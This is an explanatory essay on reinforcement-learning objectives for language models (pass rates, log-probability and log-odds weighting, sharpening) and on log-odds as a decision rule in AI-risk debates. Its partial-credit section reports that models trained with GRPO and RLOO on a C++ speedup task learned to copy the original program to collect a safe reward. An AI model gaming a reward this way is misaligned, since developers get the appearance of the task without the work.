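| About 50,000 math problems, 16 answers each | Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | GRPO | MaxRL had an equal or higher pass@1 on four tests |

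In the last experiment, MaxRL also raised pass@k above both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect verifier to pick the right answer from several attempts, the GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as the MaxRL models to do equally well.

This advantage at large k matters because of a common problem called sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model already gives readily. The model's pass@1 rises, but given many attempts, it solves fewer problems than it did before training. On GSM8K, RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and their pass@k dropped well below the starting model's as training continued. MaxRL's developers suspect that GRPO's slope contributes to sharpening, though they haven't tested this in detail. The slope rises again as p approaches 100%, which puts more weight on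 prompts the model has nearly mastered, and the slope of log-odds is even steeper there.

### Is log-probability the right objective?

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for maximizing ln p because ordinary supervised training already does so. A classifier learns by raising the log-probability of the correct label. A language model that reasons before it answers also has some probability of reaching the correct answer, but because its reasoning is sampled, developers can't compute the gradient directly. On this view, developers maximize p only because they could not easily maximize ln p.

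Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any f to plain p. They point out that ln p has no natural interpretation as a maximum likelihood estimate when a prompt has several correct answers. They also argue that every f gives the same optimization problem when there is only one prompt, and that a flexible enough model would reach a pass rate of 100% on every prompt whichever f it maximized. They compare the debate to the one between logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard ways to train a classifier, where the better choice depends on the task.

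*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids the objection about several correct answers by treating all equivalent answers as one label. The average of ln p, multiplied by the number of prompts, is then the log of the chance that the model gets every prompt right with one attempt at each. Developers rarely want to maximize that chance. A developer who wants the most right answers should judge the trained model by its average p.

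The experiments still give a reason to train on ln p, because MaxRL often achieved a higher average p too. REINFORCE trains on average p, yet on ImageNet it reached a much lower pass rate than exact training on ln p. When nearly all prompts have a low pass rate, training on an objective that is steep at low p can raise average p more than training on p itself.

Heckel and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a pass rate of 2.5%. Weighting by 1/p, as ln p does, raised the pass rate to about 80%, compared with about 74% for GRPO and RLOO. The log-odds weighting also reached only about 74%, so extra weight on hard prompts wasn't enough when nearly solved prompts also got extra weight. The choice of weighting made no meaningful difference on two other math datasets, where the models had already learned to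 reason and started from pass rates of 30% to 40%.

Their theory gives a possible reason for the split. It derives the weighting that reaches a target pass rate with the least compute, given a limit on the total weight that a method can apply as the pass rate rises. If each update takes the same compute, the best weighting is GRPO's. If the compute for an update is measured by the number of answers the model must sample to find a right one, the best weighting is 1/(p√(1−p)), which is close to that of ln p when p is small.

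The two groups disagree about whether to skip prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong. MaxRL's developers got better results by skipping them. Heckel and colleagues found that lowering the probability of all the wrong answers helped, at least with one of their other weightings, although in one experiment they had to skip such prompts for the first 50 or 100 steps. For the ln p weighting, the choice hardly affects the objective. With 16 answers per prompt, the average update follows either 15 or 16 terms of the series, so the disagreement is mostly about noise and stability.

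*CurveRL* (2026) avoids part of the choice by weighting each prompt based on the distribution of pass rates across prompts. Applying the same increasing function to every pass rate doesn't change the method's gradient.

### When the transform changes where training ends

Davis and Recht's ideal model can reach 100% on every prompt. Many developers prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence from it. The transform then affects the final result as well as how training reaches it.

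Matrenok and colleagues work out the best model for pass@k with such a penalty. In that model, the log-odds of a right answer on each prompt rise from their starting value by f′(p)/β, where p is the final pass rate and f′(p) is k(1−p)^(k−1). Suppose β is 0.5, and half the prompts start with a pass rate of 1% and the other half at 50%.

| Objective | Hard prompts, final p | Easy prompts, final p | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 |
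|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 7% | 88% | 48% | 63% |
| pass@4 | 24% | 61% | 43% | 83% |

Training for pass@4 lowers the success rate on a single attempt by five points and raises it on four attempts by twenty. The same tradeoff appeared when Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on the MATH dataset and tested them on the harder AIME 2026 competition. Models trained with k above 1 usually gained less on a single attempt but did better than the others when allowed many attempts. Their method needs only one new answer per prompt in each round because it estimates the starting pass rates once and uses them to scale each prompt's reward.

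A transform of p can't control every kind of sharpening, because p doesn't depend on which right answers the model gives. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always repeats one correct solution scores the same as one that uses all of them. In theory, a very small KL penalty breaks the tie in favor of keeping the starting model's variety. Dymetman argues that a real model can't represent that ideal mix of solutions exactly, so reducing the penalty tends to push the model toward a few solutions. A developer who wants varied solutions has to measure variety separately.

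### Tasks with partial credit

MaxRL needs right-or-wrong scores. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating each reward level as its own pass mark. Their method, TailRL, averages the log of the chance of exceeding the mark over all possible marks:

score = ∫₀¹ ln P(reward > t) dt

This has the same structure as Quiggin's rule for gambles with several prizes, which transforms the chance of getting a given prize or a better one. With only two rewards, every mark describes the same event and the score is ln p.

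Under the full formula, a model that never exceeds some reward level scores minus infinity, however reliably it earns a moderate reward. With a limited number of samples, the penalty is large but finite. This matters when training offers an easy shortcut. In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to rewrite C++ programs to run faster. A wrong program earned nothing, and a correct one earned its speedup, so copying the original earned 1. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy. The model trained with TailRL wrote more broken programs, but its average reward was 2.92. Its best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, while the other two models' best attempts gave no speedup.

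Like MaxRL, TailRL achieved higher expected reward than training directly on expected reward did. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also varied how well a maze-solving model performed at the start of training. TailRL had a large advantage when the model initially found the shortest path only about once in 10,000 attempts, and the methods performed much more alike when early successes were common.

These studies support using ln p, or something close to it, when a model rarely succeeds at first and the developer can draw many samples. They give little reason to abandon plain p or GRPO for a model that already does fairly well. The case for log-odds is weak, since their extra weight on nearly solved prompts brought no benefit in the one direct comparison.

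### Looking things up during an episode

None of this shows whether training on f(p) would teach a model to avoid information. Suppose a model can search files or run tests before it answers. Its pass rate is the probability that the episode succeeds, averaged over everything the searches and tests might show. Training applies f after that averaging, as in reading A, so it doesn't penalize the model for finding information during the episode.

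In the earlier example with a backup plan, the log-odds agent refused to read a report, even though reading it raises the chance of success from 0.55% to 0.60%. Training on the log-odds of the whole episode would therefore reward reading the report.

Across prompts, training instead applies f to each prompt's pass rate and then averages the results, as on reading B. The objective therefore depends on what counts as a separate prompt.

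### How grouping prompts changes the ranking

Suppose a task comes in two equally common variants, such as two versions of a software library. Training could lead to either of two policies. Policy A succeeds 90% of the time on the first variant and 1% on the second. Policy B succeeds 30% of the time on the first and 10% on the second.

| What training scores | Policy A | Policy B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
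| Average p | 45.5% | 20% | A |
| ln p, variant stated in the prompt | −2.36 | −1.75 | B |
| ln p, variant hidden | −0.79 | −1.61 | A |

If the prompt states the variant, there are two prompts, and training averages their log pass rates. If the variant is hidden and changes between attempts, there is one prompt, with a pass rate of 45.5% under policy A and 20% under policy B. Policy A solves more than twice as many tasks in either case, but the ln p objective ranks B higher when the prompt states the variant. Plain p ranks A higher in both cases. Log-odds do too with these numbers, but if all four pass rates were ten times smaller, log-odds would also rank B higher when the prompt states the variant.

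The ranking also depends on the number of sampled answers. With 16 answers per prompt, MaxRL's finite version of ln p still ranks A higher, because its slope near zero is limited. The ranking switches to B at 20 answers per prompt, so a developer who samples more answers to reduce noise could also change which policy training favors.

These methods estimate a pass rate from a group of answers, so the objective depends on what those answers share, not on what the model can see. If the training software picks one hidden variant and uses it for all 16 answers, each variant has its own pass rate even though the prompt never mentions it. Drawing a new variant for each answer instead averages over the variants inside f, so how the software sets random seeds can change the objective.

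Moving information from a tool into the prompt has a similar effect. If the model learns which of two library versions it has by running its first command, both versions belong to one episode and training scores them together. A developer who puts the version in the prompt to save time causes training to score them separately.

Policy B can still be better for some uses. If users make eight attempts at each task and a verifier picks out a success, B solves 76% of tasks and A solves 54%, provided each task keeps the same variant across all eight attempts. A developer who expects users to make one attempt should compare policies by average p and check whether regrouping the prompts would change the ranking.

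### Rewards for steps along the way

In a long episode, the final result gives little evidence of which steps helped, so some methods also reward intermediate steps. This can penalize gathering information again. Suppose training rewards each step by the rise in the log of the agent's chance of success, given what it has seen so far, until the agent commits to an answer. These rewards add up to the log of its chance when it commits minus the log of its chance at the start. Training now takes the log after the information arrives and before averaging over what that information might be.

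In the running project, an agent that can't use information about the state would lose an average of 0.55 nats by looking at it. If each step earned the rise in p instead, looking would earn zero on average. The loss also disappears if the last step subtracts the log of the current chance of success. This cancels what the other steps added, so the total is the same for every episode.

Counting only the rises turns the penalty for looking into a bonus. In the same project, looking would add 0.60 nats in the good state and nothing in the bad state, for an average of 0.30. The agent would then be rewarded for collecting information that it can't use.

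Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) use a reward that looks similar in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*. They trained small Qwen models to play 20 Questions, rewarding wins and each question that raised the log of the probability the model gave to the secret word. They did not penalize questions that lowered it. This reward tracks belief in the true answer, which the trainer knows, rather than the model's chance of success, so it resembles the logarithmic scoring rule. Under that rule, information helps on average if the model's beliefs are accurate. The larger model won 34% of its games, against 24% for one trained with GRPO on final results, and repeated questions also declined faster with the new reward.

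In a closer case, *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models on visual puzzles in which the agent gathers evidence and decides when to answer. A computed teacher scored answering now by the log of the chance of being right, with a small discount for time, and scored gathering evidence by the average of that log over what the agent might find. This calculation can penalize gathering evidence, yet the trained agents gathered more of it. On puzzles like those used in training, the share of answers given too early fell from 81–97% to 35–43%, depending on the model.

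The evidence in these puzzles changes the answer and usually settles it eventually. If an object is under one of two cups, guessing now has a log-probability of success of −0.69. Lifting one cup reveals the answer and raises the log-probability to zero, apart from the discount, so the teacher favors lifting.

The same kind of teacher could reject a useful check that left some doubt. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being right and ten others have 1% each. The only remaining check shows whether the leading answer is right. If it isn't, the agent has to guess among the other ten. Checking raises the chance of success from 90% to 91% but lowers the average log-probability of success from −0.11 to −0.23. No published experiment seems to have tested whether training with such rewards makes a model skip useful checks, so this prediction is an inference from the formula.

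Some methods that reward reasoning already apply the log partway through an episode. The model writes out its reasoning and is then rewarded with the log of the probability it gives to a reference answer. According to *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model learns nothing from a plain probability reward when that probability starts near zero, which is one reason to use the log. But this reward averages the log over lines of reasoning. If policies A and B's pass rates came from two equally likely lines of reasoning on one prompt, the reward would favor B, although A would be right more than twice as often.

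*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) measures the gap between this average and the log of the overall probability as the KL divergence between the model's usual reasoning and its reasoning given that it reaches the reference answer. This gap has the same formula as the earlier penalty under ln p, with the reasoning in place of the signal. *RLP* (2025) proves the corresponding inequality for a reward on thoughts during pretraining, and finds that the gap is zero only when the prediction doesn't depend on the thought.

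These rewards therefore favor reasoning that leads to the same probability every time over reasoning that sometimes succeeds completely and sometimes fails. This may make trained models reason more cautiously, but that is again an inference. A developer can shrink the gap by sampling several lines of reasoning for each prompt and averaging their probabilities before taking the log.

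## Deciding when log-odds or log-probability is a sound rule of thumb

A developer can train a model on ln p because it is steep where success is rare, and still judge the finished model by its average p. People have similarly defended using log-odds in their own decisions as a way to reach a high chance of success. Most of these defences appeared in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal to measure progress in humanity's log-odds of survival, and each depends on conditions we can check.

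### A unit that optimists and pessimists can share

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with most of the factual claims in Yudkowsky's post but liked the unit. He argued that people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still agree on how many bits a piece of work is worth. In his hypothetical example, he puts the risk at 20%, Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and some important research then succeeds spectacularly.

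| Person | Risk before | Risk after | Gain in success chance | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 1.17 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 99% | 98% | 1 point | 1.01 bits |

The two gains differ tenfold in percentage points but are almost equal in bits. Christiano thought that people arguing about such research confuse the size of its benefit with the chance that we fail anyway. Bits mostly measure the benefit, and he suspected that people really disagreed about the chance of failure.

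Another reader compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 adds log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of log-probability. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials believes that 6.64 bits remain, and someone who thinks it has ten believes that 29.9 remain, but they agree on the progress so far. Progress in log-odds, however, depends on the number of dials. With three dials, the digit raises the chance that a random guess opens the lock from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which multiplies the probability by 10 and the odds by 10.09. With only one dial, the digit would still add 3.32 bits of log-probability, but it would make success certain and so add infinite log-odds.

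Christiano also gave a model in which the agreement is exact. The work succeeds if its quality Q exceeds a threshold T. Q follows a logistic distribution with mean m and spread s, so Q = m + sZ, where the probability that Z exceeds any number z is 1/(1+e^z).

1. Success requires Z to exceed (T−m)/s, so p = 1/(1+e^((T−m)/s)).
2. The chance of failure is 1−p = e^((T−m)/s)/(1+e^((T−m)/s)).
3. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of e^((m−T)/s), so the log-odds are (m−T)/s.
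4. Research that raises the mean quality by d raises the log-odds to (m+d−T)/s, a gain of d/s.

The gain doesn't depend on T, so people who agree on d and s but disagree about the difficulty of the problem will credit the research with the same number of bits. This result depends on the shape of the distribution. If quality follows a normal distribution, raising the mean by half a standard deviation adds 0.81 nats for an optimist who places the threshold at the mean, but 1.53 nats for a pessimist who places it three standard deviations above. The pessimist gives the research almost twice as much credit. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the pessimist would give it less credit than the optimist.

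People who agree on how many bits each project adds to the log-odds of success can agree on which of two equally expensive projects to choose, even if they start with different probabilities of success. For each person, the project that adds more to the log-odds also adds more to the probability. But they may still disagree about how much to spend. If a percentage point is worth $5 million and the research costs $20 million, Christiano should fund it because it raises his probability of success by ten points, while Yudkowsky shouldn't because it raises his by only one.

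A third reader offered a version without logarithms. Two survivors of a plane crash at sea know that land lies to the west, but one thinks it is a few miles away and the other thinks a thousand. They can agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming. But if they could also stay with the wreckage and wait for a ship, the distance to land would matter, and agreeing on their progress wouldn't tell them what to do.

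It is unclear how often the unit helps in practice. One reader asked Christiano for a conversation in which it had helped, and doubted that anyone's estimates of survival were rigorous enough to make the arithmetic useful. The lock and the risks of 20% and 99% were invented examples.

### Steady gains and gambles over many rounds

Yudkowsky defended log-odds by comparing them with a gambler's bankroll. Suppose a bet has a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. Gamblers who stake everything ten times in a row end with 22% more money on average, but only about one in 840 avoids bankruptcy. A gambler who maximizes the average logarithm of their money bets 2% of it each time and, over a long series of bets, will almost certainly end up richer.

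In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, someone with a low chance of success should aim for log-odds in the short term as a way to maximize the probability of success in the long term. He gave three conditions:

1. More opportunities to gain log-odds will come later.
2. No later opportunity will add a lump sum of probability.
3. The series of opportunities can last until the chance of success is high enough for further gains to matter less.

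We can test this with a project whose log-odds start at −7 nats, a 0.09% chance of success. In each round, the team can either add 0.1 nats for certain or take an even gamble on gaining or losing 1 nat. The sure gain gives higher average log-odds, because the gamble's average change is zero. The table gives the final chance of success if the team makes the same choice every round.

| Rounds | Always the sure gain | Always the gamble |
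|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.74% |
| 20 | 0.67% | 7.4% |
| 55 | 18.2% | 18.0% |
| 140 | 99.9% | 28% |

The gamble wins a short game because, at the low end of the scale, gaining 1 nat multiplies the chance of success by about 2.7, while losing 1 nat divides it by 2.7. On average, the gamble multiplies the starting chance by about 1.54, compared with 1.11 for the sure gain. In a long game, the gambling team is as likely to drift down as up, while the steady team climbs out of the flat region and is ahead from round 55 onwards.

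So always taking the option with the higher average log-odds is good advice for 140 rounds but bad advice for five. A team that can change its choice should also consider how many rounds remain. With one round left, the gamble gives the higher probability of success whenever the present chance is below about 38%.

The second condition matters because a later lump sum of probability can make up for early losses. Suppose a team chooses between the gamble and the sure gain for five rounds, then receives 0.1 nats in each of 70 more rounds whatever it chose. A team that takes the sure gains ends with a 62% chance of success, and one that gambles ends with 50%. If an event after round five adds five percentage points to the chance of success, whatever it was, both teams instead end just above 98%. The gamblers are slightly ahead, because the five points also go to those who lost.

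The third condition also poses a difficulty. In his post, Yudkowsky predicted a handful of projects worth a few bits, then more bad news, then failure. That is closer to the five-round game than to the 140-round one, so the bankroll comparison would favor gambling.

His better argument against gambles is that people overrate them. He thought that a plan in an untested field that seems at first to have a 40% chance of working actually has almost none. In the discussion under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader took him to distrust anyone's ability to judge plans that lower the log-odds on average but seem likely to succeed if some assumption holds. When the assumption is false, such plans also harm other people's efforts.

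The five-round game shows how large the error would have to be. If the real chance of winning each gamble is 31% instead of 50%, five gambles give a 0.14% chance of success, slightly less than the 0.15% from five sure gains. Someone who overestimates gambles by that much would do better to take the sure gains, but an accurate estimate of p would also have led them to that choice.

### Present belief and the chance if work stopped

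A reader objected that the bankroll comparison conflicts with conservation of expected evidence, the rule that an agent's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. Under this rule, a team that expects to keep gaining log-odds until success is almost certain should already believe that success is almost certain. The reader allowed that a more causal model of the situation might avoid the problem.

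It does, because the project has two probabilities. One is the chance of success if work stopped now. The other is the team's current belief that the project will succeed, allowing for the work still to come. The values below are for a team that takes the sure gain over 140 rounds.

| Rounds completed | Chance if work stopped now | Present belief in success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| 70 | 50% | 99.9% |
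| 140 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Conservation of expected evidence applies to the last column, which stays the same because the team learns nothing unexpected. The middle column rises because the team is improving the project, just as a half-built bridge becomes more complete without anyone changing their forecast that it will open.

A team that gambles every round starts with a 28% belief that it will succeed. After the first gamble, its belief is about 31% or 25%, which average to 28%. Over the whole game, the average belief stays at 28%, while the team's average chance of success if it stopped work at that point rises from 0.09% to 28%.

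The objection still applies to anyone who uses one number for both the chance of success if work stopped now and the chance given all future work. If a person's 0.1% already allows for all future work, they can't also expect a long run of gains to raise it to 99.9%. The bankroll argument needs the low number to be the chance if work stopped now, so a pessimist who uses the argument should state both probabilities.

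### Searching where the success chance is nearly flat

The same reader thought log-odds made sense as a search aid and compared them to WalkSAT, a method for solving logic puzzles. A solution must satisfy every constraint in the puzzle, so an attempt that breaks one constraint fails just as much as one that breaks fifty. WalkSAT counts the broken constraints and mostly makes changes that reduce the count. Some developers likewise reward a game-playing program for clearing levels or collecting key items, although they only want it to win.

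A similar problem occurs when a program adjusts a project's log-odds in steps proportional to the slope of the objective. Suppose the log-odds start at −7 nats, the step size is 1, and the target is a 50% chance of success.

| Objective | Slope at the start | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.0009 | About 1,100 |
| ln p | 0.999 | 8 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 7 |

All three objectives lead in the same direction, and the transform only makes the early steps larger. That is also part of why MaxRL helped on tasks where models rarely succeeded.

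For people, the problem is measurement rather than step size. Most people can't judge directly whether a plan has a 0.001% or a 0.002% chance of success, but they may be able to tell that it removes an obstacle. One reader of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* saw this as the crux of the dispute over log-odds, arguing that people can tell whether a plan is more "dignified" more reliably than they can detect a change in the chance of survival. The reader compared such plans to tidying up a program without knowing where its bugs are.

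This works only if the proxy tends to lead towards success. An attempt at a logic puzzle can break only one constraint and still be many changes away from any solution, while an attempt that breaks ten can be a better starting point. WalkSAT deals with this by sometimes making a random change, even when that breaks more constraints. A team that counts bits may also need to try approaches that look worse at first from time to time.

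Counting progress on separate parts can also hide a part that is nearly impossible. If a mission has ten stages that must all work, doubling the chance of one stage always adds one bit of log-probability. But if another stage has a one-in-a-billion chance that nobody can improve, the team could add bits for years without the mission becoming likely. Before using this method, a team should ask whether the remaining stages can improve too.

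### When other people react to the news

The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that getting the information changes nothing else. That assumption fails when opponents, partners or buyers react to what the agent knows. Even an agent that maximizes the probability of success itself may then have good reason to avoid information.

For example, suppose the project in the running example, whose chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, can't succeed without an outside partner. The partner joins only if it thinks the chance of success is high enough.

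| Lowest chance the partner accepts | Chance without a report | Chance with a public report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.55% | 0.50% |
| 0.6% | 0% | 0.50% |

A public report makes the partner leave in the bad state and join in the good one, so the overall chance of success is half of 1%. The report does harm if the partner would accept a chance as low as 0.5%, because they would have joined anyway, but it is essential if they insist on at least 0.6%, because they would otherwise have stayed away. An agent that applied a penalty of 0.55 nats for learning the state would be equally reluctant to learn it in both cases.

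*Relational Communication* (2019) summarizes a general explanation by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. With the report, the partner has to be willing to join in each state, not just on average, and these extra conditions can rule out arrangements that were possible without it.

Rivals can cause similar harm. Suppose two teams want the same launch window, and each must either insist on it or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the team that insists has a 10% chance of success and the other has 4%. If both yield, each has a 7% chance, and if both insist, neither can succeed. If neither can see the other's choice, they can settle into each insisting three times in seven, which gives each a 5.7% chance. If one team moves first and the other sees the move, the first insists and the second has to yield. Seeing the move therefore cuts the second team's chance from 5.7% to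 4%.

Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, prove that almost any game has some small change that gives a player more information but leaves that player worse off, unless the possible changes are limited in advance. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) gives a game in which a little information about an opponent's move helps a player. But once information becomes cheap enough, the opponent switches to a safe strategy to avoid being exploited, and the informed player loses. That player would prefer to commit to ignoring the information.

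News can also be worth avoiding in markets because it can remove the chance to share a risk. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) starts with identical people who own the same amounts of corn and can't change how much they will have. Each has 100 units now, with a 60% chance of having 200 next year and a 40% chance of having 80.

| Who learns next year's result | Expected utility |
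|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.54 |
| One person, who trades at the old prices | 10.21 |
| One person, who also speculates on the price change | 10.88 |
| Everyone | 9.54 |

A person who alone learns the result gains at the expense of the others. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once and nobody can do better than keep their own corn. When people own different amounts in the two cases, an announcement before they trade does harm, because it leaves each person with a good or bad position they could have insured against. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to stay silent until they had traded.

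The same argument can produce a penalty of exactly ln p from ordinary expected utility. Suppose the founder of the running project has utility equal to the logarithm of money, and no wealth except the right to $1 billion if the project succeeds. The founder wants to sell that right to investors who pay its average value.

| When the state becomes public | Sale price | Sure sum the founder likes equally |
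|---|---|---|
| After the sale | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Before the sale | $10 million or $1 million | $3.16 million |

The founder would give up as much as $2.34 million of the sale price to delay the announcement. On a log scale, the loss from the early announcement is 0.55 nats, the same as the penalty for learning the state under ln p. Here p determines a price, and the logarithm describes the founder's attitude to money.

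The founder's reason for refusing early news disappears after the sale. Hirshleifer likewise found no aversion to news once people have made the trades they want. The reason also weakens if the news helps someone make a better product. If a backup plan would give the project a 0.3025% chance of success in the bad state, the two possible sale prices are $10 million and $3.025 million, and the founder is indifferent to the early announcement. A log-odds agent needed almost the same backup to accept the report, but an agent interested only in success doesn't have the founder's reason for refusing.

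Learning the news in secret may not help if other people can infer it. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) describes an insurer that can buy information about a customer's risk. If it learns that a loss is certain, it won't offer a policy. An offer therefore reassures the customer, who will pay less for cover. In the extreme case, an insurer that knew exactly who would suffer a loss would offer policies only to people who didn't need them. So the insurer won't pay for any information, whatever the customer's initial risk.

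A team can test whether its reasons for refusing to see a report are strategic by imagining that nobody else would ever find out, even from the team's actions, that it had seen the report. If it would look at the report in that case, it should model how others would react and choose whatever gives the highest chance of success. If it would still refuse, other people's reactions don't explain the refusal.

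### Two possible worlds

A team with no rivals or partners can still make a bad choice by averaging log-odds. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its problem is nearly hopeless, with a 0.01% chance of success, and a 10% chance that the problem is manageable, with a 30% chance of success. One project would double the odds of success if the problem is nearly hopeless, and another would raise them by half if it is manageable.

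| Project | Gain in average log-odds | Gain in log-odds of overall chance | Gain in success chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds in the nearly hopeless world | 0.62 nats | 0.003 nats | 0.009 points |
| Raises the odds by half in the manageable world | 0.04 nats | 0.27 nats | 0.91 points |

The first project raises average log-odds 15 times as much as the second, but the second adds about 100 times as much to the chance of success. Christiano thought log-odds were the right way for a pessimist to prepare for good surprises. That is true on reading A, which uses the log-odds of the overall chance, but false on reading B.

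Uncertainty of this kind also makes bits less useful as a shared unit. A project that doubled the odds in both worlds would raise the overall odds by only 57%, or 0.65 bits instead of 1. Two people who agree about its effect in each world could still disagree about its overall effect if they give the worlds different probabilities.

Choosing the second project is consistent with Yudkowsky's warning against acting as if a convenient assumption were true, because the calculation gives the manageable world a probability of only 10%. The second project remains better unless that probability falls below about 0.11%.

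His warning applies when people make several such assumptions without keeping count. If the second project helps only when three independent assumptions all hold, and each has a 10% chance, the chance that all three hold is 0.1%, which is just low enough to make the first project better.

### Maxipok and outcomes between success and failure

Some readers asked how Yudkowsky's proposal differed from "maxipok", an older rule by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under maxipok, people who want to benefit the world impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

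Maximizing the log-odds of an OK outcome ranks options the same way as maxipok, as long as the log-odds are those of the overall chance. One reader saw Yudkowsky's version as maxipok with practical advice added. On this reading, the advice is that most plans that seem to offer a small chance of success are wishful thinking, but that many smaller steps could make an unexpected good plan more likely to work.

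Both rules treat all OK outcomes as equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects to this with the example of a hypothetical strong world government. Forming it would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If a future without the government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, but maxipok still favors forming it.

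Log-odds make this problem worse when they are traded off against another goal. Removing the last 1% of risk adds infinite log-odds, so someone who weighed log-odds against the quality of the future would accept any finite loss of quality to remove it. If the government instead cut the risk from 1% to 0.01%, it would add 4.6 nats, about as much as raising the chance of survival from 1% to 50%. Someone who used plain probabilities would accept a 5% loss of quality to eliminate the risk only if the risk had started above 5%.

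Bostrom made his approach conditional on the likely outcomes falling fairly clearly into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines reasons to expect this, such as the idea that any sufficiently good society will develop into a nearly ideal one, and finds them inadequate. The value of a future under a permanent dictator, for instance, could lie almost anywhere between very bad and very good, depending on what the dictator wanted.

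One commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected to calling the maxipok principle false, because Bostrom had offered it as a rule of thumb. The commenter wanted to judge it by how often it gave good answers compared with other rules people might use. This is a reasonable standard, and log-odds should meet it too. A rule based only on the chance of success is much more suitable for a rocket launch, which either reaches orbit or doesn't, than for a choice that also changes what success is worth.

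### Dignity, hope and playing to outs

The remaining defence of log-odds is that they keep people working when success seems out of reach. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* compares adopting log-odds as a goal with believing that success is more likely than it is. Either could lead to worse decisions, but a false belief can also distort a person's other beliefs and make their predictions worse. According to the post, Yudkowsky thinks a substitute goal does less damage.

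That depends on the goal. In the example of the two worlds, someone who pretended that the problem was manageable would correctly choose the second project. Someone who averaged log-odds over the worlds would choose the first and gain about a hundredth as much. Someone who maximized the log-odds of the overall chance of success would still choose the second, though that goal could change how much time or money they were willing to spend.

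*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposes a different attitude. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win them the game. A player who plays to their outs stops trying to lose slowly and prepares for one of those cards to appear, however unlikely. The post claims that this is Yudkowsky's strategy with a more motivating name.

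Playing to one's outs and maximizing dignity are the same strategy if both mean maximizing the overall chance of success, but they can differ if dignity means average log-odds. In the five-round game, playing to one's outs means taking the gambles, which give a 0.74% chance of success, while maximizing average log-odds means taking the sure gains, which give a 0.15% chance. One reader therefore thought that playing to one's outs might satisfy the axioms of expected utility in a way that maximizing log-odds doesn't.

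Other readers replied that people facing an unfamiliar problem can't list their outs the way card players can. Suppose a bold play wins only if the next card is one of two in a deck of 40, a 5% chance. A cautious play has no outs the player knows of, but has an 8% chance of winning through an opponent's mistake. A player who counts only known outs will choose the bold play, even though it is less likely to win. Readers also worried that a hundred people pursuing separate outs would interfere with each other, and that the phrase could encourage drastic plans.

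Even a complete list of outs doesn't show how much to sacrifice for a chance of success. One reader pointed out that a sacrifice might be justified if it raised the chance of survival by 2%, but not if it raised it by 0.02%. A player in a game can ignore such sacrifices because winning is the only aim, but people working on a real problem usually can't.

The evidence about motivation comes mostly from personal accounts. The post on playing to outs cites a conversation with a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from constantly hearing that every plan would fail. One reader thought that facing the grim odds had been important, but that many people would do better daily work by thinking about outs.
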